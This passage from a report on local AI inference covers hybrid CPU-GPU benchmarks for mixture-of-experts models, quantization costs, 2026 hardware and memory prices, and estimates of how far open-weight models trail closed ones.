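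Adding graphics cards helps because they can hold some of the routed experts. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025), written by the KTransformers developers, reports tests on a server with two Xeon processors and eight L20 cards. With 4-bit DeepSeek-V3 and a single user, eight cards were only 26 per cent faster than one. With eight users, eight cards produced 3.6 times the total output of one, and each user got nearly 20 tokens a second. In a heavier test of DeepSeek-R1 with up to 40 conversations at a time, the average gap between tokens was 0.43 seconds, or a little over 2 tokens a second per user. LMSYS calls these cards consumer-grade, although Nvidia makes the L20 for data centres.

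### Desktop computers and a 2011 workstation

A desktop computer has perhaps a tenth of the memory of these servers, its processor usually has no AMX instructions, and its owner tends to have other programs open. In *APTO*, Zhong, Wang and Chen (2026) studied the problem of other programs running at the same time, using a PC with a 24-core Intel processor, 96 gigabytes of system memory and an RTX 5080 graphics card with 16 gigabytes of its own memory. The largest model they tested was Qwen3-30B-A3B.

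Researchers replayed the work of coding agents, AI systems that write software and run tools to test it. In one replay, the tools' CPU use jumped from 2 to 96 per cent in less than a second. The time to compute one expert on the CPU tripled at the 75th percentile and rose almost sixfold at the 99th. A program that assigns experts to the CPU in advance can't adjust to such a jump, so the graphics card sits idle until the CPU catches up. With software compiling in the background, KTransformers took 3.6 times as long per token as it did when running alone.

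Apto puts the chosen experts of each layer into a queue with two ends. The graphics card takes experts from one end and the processor from the other, each fetching another when it finishes, so whichever is faster at that moment does more of the work. When only one expert is left, both compute it and the program keeps the result that arrives first. Compared with four existing approaches, Apto generated text 1.5 times as fast on average when it had the PC to itself and 3.5 times as fast alongside other work. Under the heaviest load, however, it processed prompts at only 81 per cent of the speed of FineMoE, which leaves all the experts to the graphics card. The tests ran one or four requests at a time, each producing just 48 tokens.

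In *Automated Tensor Scheduling for Hybrid CPU-GPU LLM Inference on Consumer Devices*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) identify heat as another difficulty. Under sustained load, a laptop slows its processor to avoid overheating, which also slows token generation. Their program measures how much time each matrix would save on the graphics card per byte of graphics memory, keeps those that save the most time per byte there, and revises its plan before every token. They report generation up to 3.3 times as fast as llama.cpp with the same amount of graphics memory, and prompt processing up to 1.9 times as fast.

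Opus and Lu (2026), in *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6 GB 2011 GPU*, used much less powerful hardware. They ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters, on a workstation with a Tesla C2075 graphics card and two Xeon processors of similar age. They first had to shrink the model, so they removed half of the experts in each layer and stored the rest at 4 bits, which left a file of 10.5 gigabytes.

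Despite the paper's title, the old graphics card only processes the prompt, receiving the experts from system memory one layer at a time. The processors generate the answer. A single user got 8.6 tokens a second, a comfortable reading speed, but first had to wait 37.5 seconds for a prompt of 947 tokens and 78 seconds for one of 1,871, or about 25 prompt tokens a second. When the same prompt was repeated, saved intermediate results cut the longer wait to half a second. Opus and Lu had to write the whole inference program by hand because current software no longer supports the card. They checked that the smaller model still worked well with only a small exam-grading task, which is weak evidence.

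They also found that cutting the number of experts per layer from 256 to 128 nearly halved the memory the model needed but did not change generation speed. This is what one would expect if speed depends on active parameters.

### The OLMoE study

Alfarizy and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from their OLMoE tests that the resources needed to run a model depend on its total parameters when hardware bandwidth is limited. They compared OLMoE with three dense models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, using an Apple M2 Pro laptop and a Jetson Orin Nano circuit board. All three are much smaller than OLMoE, which has 6.9 billion parameters in total, so the study can't show whether a dense model of that size would have run faster or slower.

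All four models ran at about 4 bits per parameter, for one user, with prompts of up to 1,500 words and answers of up to 256 tokens. These were the generation speeds:

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | M2 Pro (tokens a second) | Jetson (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 | 127 | 33 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.3 | 115 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 88 | 25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0 | 60 | 15 |

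On the laptop, the models rank in the same order by speed as by active parameters. On the Jetson, OLMoE and Qwen2.5 switch places. Energy use on the Jetson gives the conclusion more support, since OLMoE used about twice as much energy per token as Llama. But OLMoE used about the same amount as Gemma, which has less than a third of OLMoE's total parameters, so energy use did not follow total parameters either, and only memory use did.

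OLMoE still runs more slowly than its active parameter count would suggest. To find out why, Alfarizy and colleagues modified llama.cpp to time each step and found that on the Jetson the router accounted for less than 9 per cent of the computing time in the MoE layers. They suspect the slowdown comes from the overhead of gathering the right experts and recombining their results, along with pressure on memory.

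On the laptop, OLMoE took 8.7 milliseconds per token and Llama took 7.8, a difference of about 0.06 milliseconds for each of OLMoE's 16 layers. A delay of that size would hardly matter on the server that Wang and colleagues used, where each layer of DeepSeek-R1 takes about 0.8 milliseconds. OLMoE's penalty on the Jetson was much larger, at 14 milliseconds per token, although this may be partly because the Jetson's memory was full.

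The study therefore does not disprove the speed formula, and it provides little evidence about CPUs because both devices ran the models on their graphics cores.

### How close the servers come to the ceiling

The next table compares single-user generation speeds with the memory ceiling. For the Intel server, which has no graphics card, the ceiling is based on all active parameters. For the other machines, it is based only on the routed experts, which the CPU has to read, and leaves out the graphics card's time.

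| Test | Model | Bits per parameter | Measured (tokens a second) | Ceiling (tokens a second) | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, two Xeon 6980P | Dense 70B | 8 | 13.1 | 24 | 54% |
| LMSYS, two Xeon 6980P | DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 14.7 | 46 | 32% |
| LMSYS, two Xeon 6980P | Qwen3-235B | 8 | 19.3 | 77 | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues, two Xeon 8452Y and an A100 | DeepSeek-V3 | 16 | 5.9 | 11 | 54% |
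| Wang and colleagues, two EPYC 9355 and an RTX 5090 | DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 21.5 | 60 | 36% |
| Wang and colleagues, two EPYC 9355 and an RTX 5090 | DeepSeek-R1 | about 4.8 | 28 | 100 | 28% |

On each server with more than one result, the share falls as the model needs fewer bytes per token, because attention, coordination and the graphics card's work take time that doesn't shrink along with the experts. Going from 8 bits to about 4.8 should make reading the experts 1.7 times as fast, but on the EPYC server it made generation only 1.3 times as fast. The largest models therefore have these overheads too, but they still benefit from sparse activation.

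Cheaper servers with less memory bandwidth may slow down less than Wang and colleagues expect. They predict that speed will fall roughly in line with bandwidth, but they also found that the experts' work on the CPU takes about 60 per cent of generation time. Halving the bandwidth would double that time and leave the rest unchanged, slowing 8-bit DeepSeek-R1 from 21.5 to about 13 tokens a second. They did not test such a machine.

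Nearly all of these figures come from people measuring their own software, and in Intel's case their own chips too. They also choose how to configure the rival software. Chen and colleagues had to extend llama.cpp before it could divide experts between the two kinds of processor. Zhong and colleagues ran KTransformers with an older instruction set and without expert deferral, which they left out because it changes the model's output. Such choices can be reasonable and still make a rival look slow, so the absolute speeds are probably safer to rely on than the speedups over rivals.

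The tested workloads are lighter than many current uses of these models. Chen and colleagues measured generation after prompts of 32 tokens. A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 may write thousands of tokens before it starts its answer, and at the Intel server's 14.7 tokens a second, 5,000 tokens of reasoning take almost six minutes. A coding agent has to read files and tool output at every step, so it depends heavily on prompt speed, where a machine without a good graphics card is weakest.

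## Compression, memory and the price of a capable machine

The machines in those tests ran models at between about 4 and 16 bits per parameter. Using fewer bits makes a model's file smaller and faster to read, but it also changes the parameter values. A heavily compressed model may therefore not perform like the version whose benchmark scores its developer published. Buyers who can afford less memory have to accept more compression, and memory became far more expensive in 2026.

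### How quantization works

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantization rounds each parameter to the nearest value on a coarse scale. The quantization program takes a small block of parameters and finds the largest, ignoring minus signs. It picks a scaling factor that puts this parameter at the end of the range, divides the whole block by the factor and rounds the results to whole numbers. The file stores the whole numbers and the factor, and the inference program multiplies each number by the factor when it needs the block.

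Suppose a block contains the parameters 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and −0.04. With 4 bits, the whole numbers can run from −7 to 7, so the factor is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10. The last column below is the sum of the four parameters, which is what a layer would compute if its four inputs were all 1.

| Format | Factor | Whole numbers in the file | Recovered parameters | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.70, −0.31, 0.12, −0.04 | 0.47 |
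| 8 bits | 0.0055 | 127, −56, 22, −7 | 0.700, −0.309, 0.121, −0.039 | 0.474 |
| 4 bits | 0.10 | 7, −3, 1, 0 | 0.70, −0.30, 0.10, 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 bits | 0.70 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.70, 0, 0, 0 | 0.70 |

A real layer adds up thousands of products, and many of the rounding errors cancel out. But one unusually large parameter can still make the others in its block inaccurate. If the first number were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the 4-bit factor would be 1 and the other three parameters would become zero. Common formats limit this problem by using small blocks. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 parameters and NVFP4 uses blocks of 16. Each block also stores an 8-bit factor, so the formats take 4.25 and 4.5 bits per parameter, respectively.

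Even those figures can be too low for a whole file. Classmethod's *I tried running Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer 30B on DGX Spark* lists three versions of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August 2026. The 16-bit version is 59.55 gigabytes, the NVFP4 version is 25.42 and a version for llama.cpp is 15.88. The NVFP4 version averages nearly 7 bits per parameter because it compresses only 364 matrices in the text layers and leaves the vocabulary tables and image encoder uncompressed. File size is therefore a better guide for buyers than the "4-bit" in the name.

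Most compressed files are made by rounding the parameters of a finished model, but a developer can instead build the rounding into training. At each step, the program computes with rounded parameters but applies its corrections to a more precise copy, so the model learns parameters that still work after rounding. OpenAI trained its two gpt-oss models with MXFP4 experts in the final stages, then tested and released them in that format. Someone who runs gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI's file therefore has the model that OpenAI tested. If a third party compressed the model later, the user needs separate evidence of how well that version performs.

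### What the rounding costs

For models compressed after training, 8 bits is usually safe, while results at 4 bits depend on the task. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming problems that require long reasoning. They found practically no loss when they reduced the parameters to 4 bits and left the rest of the computation at 16, but lower precision carried significant risks to accuracy.

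Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) got worse results with long inputs. In *Does Quantization Affect Models' Performance on Long-Context Tasks?*, they gave five dense models texts of more than 64,000 tokens and also asked for long answers. On average, 8-bit versions lost about 0.8 per cent of their accuracy. The 4-bit versions lost as much as 59 per cent, and their losses tended to be larger when the text was not in English. One 4-bit method barely affected Qwen-2.5 72B but lowered Llama-3.1 70B's accuracy by 32 per cent on the same task. Short tests can therefore miss losses that matter to someone who wants a private model to read a large set of contracts.

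More careful methods use more bits for some layers than for others. For Muse Glimmer, Meta searched for the best mixture of 4-, 5- and 6-bit layers, according to RadixArk's *Muse Glimmer q4k dynamic MLX*. Digital Trends reports that this version loses 0.2 per cent of the original's accuracy and needs a graphics card with 32 gigabytes, while a smaller version for 24-gigabyte cards loses 1 per cent. These losses are small, but an average over many tests can hide a large drop on one.

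The largest models people run at home often need heavier compression. For Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple's Mac Studio*, the testers wanted to fill a 256-gigabyte machine with open models near the top of the capability rankings. They ran GLM 5.3 Flash at 4 bits, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fitted only at 2, and even then there was no room for the small helper model that DeepSeek's version uses to speed up generation. The testers measured speed but did not check whether the answers were still as good. Developers and benchmark organisations normally test a model at its released precision, so V4.1 Flash's ranking is weak evidence of how capable the 2-bit version is. GLM 5.3 Flash might be the better model on that machine even if it ranks lower, but finding out would require testing both compressed files.

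### Removing experts and reading from disk

Deleting whole experts also makes an MoE model smaller. Someone runs sample text through the model, ranks the experts in each layer by how much they contribute, and deletes the lowest-ranked ones. The router then chooses among the rest. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, rank each expert by the weight the router gives it and the size of its output. They removed half of the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2 with almost no loss on code generation and tool use.

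That is a surprisingly good result for models whose developers trained them to use all the experts about equally. It may not carry over to other work, since the tests covered the skills people most want from these models, and pruning could remove knowledge that the sample text doesn't cover without anyone noticing. Opus and Lu's halved Qwen model, which ran on the 2011 workstation, passed only one narrow test. In any case, a pruned model is a new model and needs its own benchmark results.

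Reading from disk leaves the model unchanged. The program keeps as much of the file as possible in memory and fetches the other experts from a solid-state drive when the router picks them. How well this works depends mainly on how much of the file does not fit in memory. Pinggy (2026), a company that sells remote access to home machines, lists this method among the ways to run a model that is too big for a single Mac.

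Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token. Its file is 1.56 terabytes, so each token requires about 58 gigabytes of parameters. A computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can hold a third of the file. If the needed parameters are spread evenly through the file, the computer has to read 39 gigabytes per token from disk, which takes more than five seconds at 7 gigabytes a second. A 500-token answer would take about three quarters of an hour. Keeping in memory the parts that every token uses would shorten the wait, but the method would still be suited to overnight jobs.

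### Current models and their sizes

The files below are the developers' own versions if those use about 4 bits per parameter. The Qwen model's size is calculated at 4.5 bits per parameter.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | File (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | 3.6 | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer (dense) | 30 | 30 | 16 to 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 | 3 | 20 |
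| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 5.1 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 | 13 | 160 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 | 42 | 493 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | 1,400 to 1,560 |

The two figures for Kimi K3's size probably differ because one is an estimate. Digital Trends wrote at the release that the weights were expected to take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, the size of 2.8 trillion parameters at exactly 4 bits each. Pinggy gives 1.56 terabytes for the official file. Scaling factors and uncompressed parts could easily account for the difference.

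Muse Glimmer shows that a strong small model doesn't have to be a mixture of experts. Meta made it by distillation, using the larger Muse Spark to teach it. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a dense model with 27.9 billion parameters for text and 1.9 billion for images. Muse Glimmer's file is about the same size as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's, but on an ordinary desktop processor its maximum speed is only about a tenth as high.

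The difference matters much less on a fast graphics card. Digital Trends reports 74.9 tokens a second on an RTX 5090, and 233.4 with speculative decoding, a technique that suits dense models well. Muse Glimmer also needs little working memory for long texts, because three out of every four layers attend to only the last 2,048 tokens. Classmethod's machine set aside 76.6 gibibytes for 4.8 million tokens, or about 17 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a full conversation of 131,000 tokens would take a little over 2 gigabytes. A dense model of this size is a sensible choice for someone who already has a good graphics card.

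### What fits on which machine

A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can only just hold gpt-oss-20b, as long as little else is running. Apple tested that model and a 4-bit Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on a 24-gigabyte MacBook Pro. A 32-gigabyte machine has room for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and some long documents. A gaming PC with a 24- or 32-gigabyte graphics card can run Muse Glimmer on the card alone. If the PC also has 96 gigabytes of system memory, it can run gpt-oss-120b by hybrid inference.

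Larger models need machines that few people already own. The prices below are from October and November 2026. Totals for multiple machines are the price of one machine multiplied by the number needed, except for the four smaller Macs.

| Machine | Memory (gigabytes) | Price | Largest model above that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell box with Nvidia's GB10 chip | 128 | about $10,000 | gpt-oss-120b |
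| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 256 | from about $9,500 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 | from $22,299 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Four of the 256-gigabyte Macs | 1,024 | about $38,000 | Muse Spark Open |
| Two of the 512-gigabyte Macs | 1,024 | about $44,600 | Muse Spark Open |
| Four of the 512-gigabyte Macs | 2,048 | about $89,200 | Kimi K3, by size alone |

These prices would have been much lower a year earlier. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026) reports that a 512-gigabyte Mac Studio cost $9,499 in March 2025. Apple withdrew that option in March 2026 as memory became scarce, dropped the 256-gigabyte option by May and brought back the 512-gigabyte option in October at $22,299. Upgrading from 96 to 512 gigabytes now costs $15,500, or about $37 per gigabyte, compared with less than $10 in 2025. Appleosophy's *Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM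 now available; starts at $22,299* (2026) adds that the machine takes seven to eight weeks to ship.

Apple's increase is roughly in line with the market. AI data centres are buying up memory faster than manufacturers can make it. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, worldwide revenue from DRAM, the chips used for system memory, rose 369 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4 per cent. The average price must therefore have risen to about four and a half times its earlier level. TechRadar also reports that the price of a standard 2-gigabyte DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

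At that price, the chips for the gaming PC's 96 gigabytes cost about $2,300, up from about $420. Matthew Carrigan's home-built server, which had 768 gigabytes, cost around $6,000 altogether in January 2025. Its memory chips alone would now cost over $18,000, not counting the extra ones that servers use to correct errors. Unlike a single Mac, a server of that size can hold all of Muse Spark Open. Used servers with an older type of memory may be cheaper, but their lower bandwidth makes generation slower.

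Nvidia's small desktop machines have also become expensive and harder to buy. Tom's Hardware found that a pair of GB10 boxes, linked to hold the larger models, costs between $15,000 and $20,000, and that Lenovo had temporarily stopped selling its version. The pair was much faster than a single Mac Studio on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, mostly because better software was available for the Nvidia machines. The pair processed the longest prompts in under five minutes, while the Mac took 10 to 25. With GLM 5.3 Flash, the testers tripled the Mac's generation speed by switching from llama.cpp to another inference program, TensorFold, with settings and a compressed file made for Apple's chips. Before choosing a machine, a buyer therefore has to check which programs support the intended model on it.

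### Two linked Mac Studios

Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026 and promoted it as a model for Apple's desktop computers. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that it "runs great on new Mac Studios". The 4-bit file takes up 493 of the largest Mac's 512 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 19 for the operating system, the key-value cache and everything else. TechRadar reports that Apple's engineers say the model can't fit on one machine. Meta's instructions call for two 512-gigabyte Macs or four with 256 gigabytes each. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) says the four-Mac setup costs roughly $38,000.

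There are two ways to divide a model among computers. In pipeline parallelism, the first Mac holds the first half of the layers and the second Mac holds the rest. Each token passes through one machine and then the other, so with a single user one of them is always idle. In tensor parallelism, each Mac holds a slice of every matrix and they all compute at the same time. But they have to combine their results several times per layer, so any delay in the connection adds up across the layers.

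Apple solved most of this problem with remote direct memory access, which lets one Mac write into another's memory over a Thunderbolt cable without going through the usual network software. In *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, the research firm Creative Strategies reported that Kimi K2 ran on four Macs of the previous generation at 5 tokens a second over an ordinary connection and 25 with direct access.

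With the same technique, four new Macs generate over 36 tokens a second with Muse Spark Open and 8,192 tokens of context, according to Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026). That is comfortably faster than most people read, but only about a fifth of what the Macs' memory bandwidth would allow. At the file's average of 4.8 bits per parameter, the 42 billion active parameters take up about 25 gigabytes. Each Mac can read 1.2 terabytes a second, so four could in theory reach almost 190 tokens a second. The time not spent reading memory presumably goes to communication and to the fixed overheads that also slowed the servers.

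The cluster shows that a small firm or a wealthy enthusiast can run one of the strongest open-weight models without a data centre. However, Meta's benchmark results apply to the Macs only if the 4-bit version performs as well as the version Meta tested. Mint (2026) reports that Meta tried the model on local jobs such as changing the code of a social-media app and cutting video clips for phones, but these developer demonstrations do not establish how much performance the 4-bit version loses.

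### What a million tokens cost

Suppose a server draws 500 watts and generates 10 tokens a second, which is realistic for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size. In a day it produces 864,000 tokens and uses 12 kilowatt-hours. At $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $1.80, or about $2.08 per million tokens.

Hosted services charge less than that for comparable weights. In September 2025 DeepSeek cut the price of V3.2, which is about as large as V3, to $0.42 per million output tokens. The home server's electricity alone costs five times as much. For its electricity cost to match DeepSeek's price, the server would have to generate about 50 tokens a second at the same power, which is faster than any single-user result for a DeepSeek model of that size in the tests above. Hosted services are cheaper mainly because a data centre serves many customers at once and because hosts compete to offer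 the same weights.

The machine costs more than the electricity. If the $38,000 Mac cluster ran Muse Spark Open at 36 tokens a second day and night for four years, it would produce about 4.5 billion tokens, at a purchase cost of more than $8 per million. Hardly anyone uses a private machine around the clock, and at two hours a day the purchase cost rises to about $100 per million tokens.

Engadget suggests that a few Mac Studios might be a good deal for an organisation that spends heavily on tokens. They could be, compared with the price of a closed model, but the organisation could also rent Muse Spark Open, which Mint says is available from Together AI, Groq and several other hosts. It would get the same weights without buying hardware, and many employees could use them at once, which is hard on a small cluster.

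Saving money is therefore rarely a good reason to run a large model locally. It can be a good reason to run a small one on a computer that someone already owns, where the only extra cost is a little electricity. Otherwise the reasons are mostly privacy, offline use and the assurance that no host can change or withdraw the model. TechRadar mentions that Christie's, the auction house, runs local models on Mac Studios. People who want to hide harmful requests also value that privacy and so have a reason to pay more, and a high price per token may matter little to them if they need only a few thousand tokens.

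### Smaller needs and larger models

A given level of ability needs less computing every year, while the best open-weight models keep growing. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured the first of these trends in *The Price of Progress* (2025). For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest available price, and estimated how the cost of reaching the same score changed between April 2024 and late 2025. The cost fell by a factor of five to ten per year on science questions and competition mathematics. After restricting the analysis to open-weight models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they estimate that better algorithms account for about a factor of three.

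Those figures measure prices, but a home user needs to know about memory, which an MoE design does not save. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the spread of MoE designs may be one reason why prices fell fastest for the more capable models. Memory needs have also fallen, though probably more slowly than prices. If they had not, models that run on a single consumer graphics card could not catch up with the frontier within a year or less, as Epoch AI found they do.

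In 2026 the memory shortage cancelled much of this progress for new buyers. Memory prices rose on average to four and a half times their earlier level, so even if a given ability needed only a third of the memory it had needed a year before, that memory would have cost one and a half times as much. Owners of older machines got the full benefit, because they could download better models and run them in memory they already had. Tom's Hardware expects prices to keep rising, but memory has been through gluts as well as shortages before, so its cost could become a smaller obstacle again within a few years.

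Waiting helps less with the largest models, because they keep growing. DeepSeek-V3 had 671 billion parameters in December 2024, Kimi K2 had a trillion in July 2025 and Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion a year later. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. In 2025, a $9,499 Mac could hold DeepSeek-V3, then among the best open-weight models, at 4.5 bits per parameter with memory to spare. A Mac with the same amount of memory now costs $22,299 and is slightly too small for Muse Spark Open. Kimi K3 would need four of them.

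## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Someone who buys a machine big enough to run one of the largest open-weight models gets an AI somewhat behind the best closed ones. Most estimates from 2026 put the lag at four to eight months, although one July ranking put an open-weight model only weeks behind. The estimates differ partly because researchers test different skills and treat near misses and suspiciously good scores differently.

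### Measuring the distance

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching it. The gap is the difference between the best closed score and the best open-weight score on a given day. Epoch AI calculates both from its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on this scale.

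Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 in a table that Epoch AI published in May. The first closed model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind.

The gap in points changes only when a new model comes out, while the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. When Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro already scored 157.7, about 6 points higher. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4, and the gap jumped to almost 8 points while the lag grew by three days. An open-weight model's lag is therefore shortest on the day it is released. By 28 May, Kimi K2.6 was more than six months behind.

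The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, the model would score below GPT-5 and trail closed models by more than eight months, and at the top it would beat GPT-5.4 Pro. The order of two models is more certain than these ranges suggest, because some errors raise or lower both scores together. To account for this, Epoch AI recalculates the whole index many times from random samples of the benchmark results and compares the two models within each recalculation.

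A lag can be measured this way only after an open-weight model has matched a given closed one, so the measure can't show when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model.

### Epoch AI's averages

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months. In October 2025, using data from January 2023 onwards, it put the average lag at three months and the average gap at around 7 points. In May 2026 it estimated a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points for the first five months of that year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

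For the latest estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. This rule is generous to open-weight models, because one counts as level with an older closed model if it scores higher in just 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI requires the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, as in the Kimi K2.6 example, the average lag rises from four months to six.

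The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, since one average covers almost three years and the other covers five months. Gaps in index points are even harder to compare, because Epoch AI refits the index as new results come in. In October 2025, it illustrated the 7-point gap with the difference between two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, which then scored 144.2 and 150. By May 2026, o3's score had risen to 147.3 and GPT-5's was still 150, so the difference had shrunk by more than half although neither model had changed.

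### Eras, rankings and Kimi K3

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole history of language models, because developers soon master the current tests. They divide that history into three eras and use benchmarks from each to measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began the era.

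In the first era, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had a combined score of 75.7 and Meta's Llama 2 70B had 39.9. Meta did not close that gap until July 2024, with the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The second era began in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first model to write out long reasoning before answering, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 caught up after 8.5 months. The third era, that of agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 passed after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era.

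Three eras are not many to base a trend on, and the last figure depends on the choice of starting model. The last era starts from Opus 4.5 because experts found it more reliable in use, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher on the study's own benchmarks, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. Measured from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by less than a third. The method also doesn't measure how far closed models advance in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days after Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5.

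Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, made the lag look much shorter. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages and other front-end code in tests by Arena, a company that ranks models. On Arena's broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 came out in June. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, it trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the index of Artificial Analysis, another evaluator. If Fable 5 was the first closed model to score higher, Kimi K3 trailed by at most about six weeks on that index, plus the eleven days before Moonshot released the weights. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the result overturned the conventional view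 that Chinese models lag by six to eight months.

Rankings of this kind have caused excitement before. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) complained in February that a new open-weight model sets off the same discussion every four to six months, while the actual lag stays at about six months. Lambert builds open models at the research institute Ai2 and calls himself one of their biggest advocates, so he has no obvious reason to play them down. However, he was writing five months before Kimi K3 came out. In Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks, Kimi K3 may even score higher than Fable 5. They still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real tasks.

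### The American government's tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

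To combine its benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI uses a computer to find the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, each with a margin of nearly 30 points. On this scale, Opus 4.6 would have a 76 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, and GPT-5.5 would have a 93 per cent chance.

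The difference between two months and eight comes from the choice of tests. These are the percentages of tasks solved on six of CAISI's nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 74 | 79 | 81 |
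| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Only to a few outsiders | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench (software) | No | 44 | 60 | 78 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is almost level with Opus 4.6 on the first three tests and far behind on the others. Keeping questions private can explain only part of this pattern, because the deficit on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, is similar to that on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. The tests with the smallest gaps also tend to be ones where every model scores near the maximum, which leaves little room for a difference. Harder tests seem to lengthen the measured lag even when the questions are public.

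CAISI has a mandate to advance American leadership in AI, so its choices deserve a close look. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one of them to check that it was running the model properly. The table also includes results where DeepSeek V4 Pro did well.

Two months later the same centre found a shorter lag for a newer model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2, released in June, as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but it solved 42 per cent of PortBench, well below even the older Opus 4.6.

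CAISI's earlier tests show how much the lag depends on the skill, though they don't measure it in months. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the strongest Chinese model. It scored 93 per cent on problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, slightly above GPT-5, which was three months old. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software, it scored 56 per cent, while Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months old, scored 67 per cent.

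### How far behind at hacking

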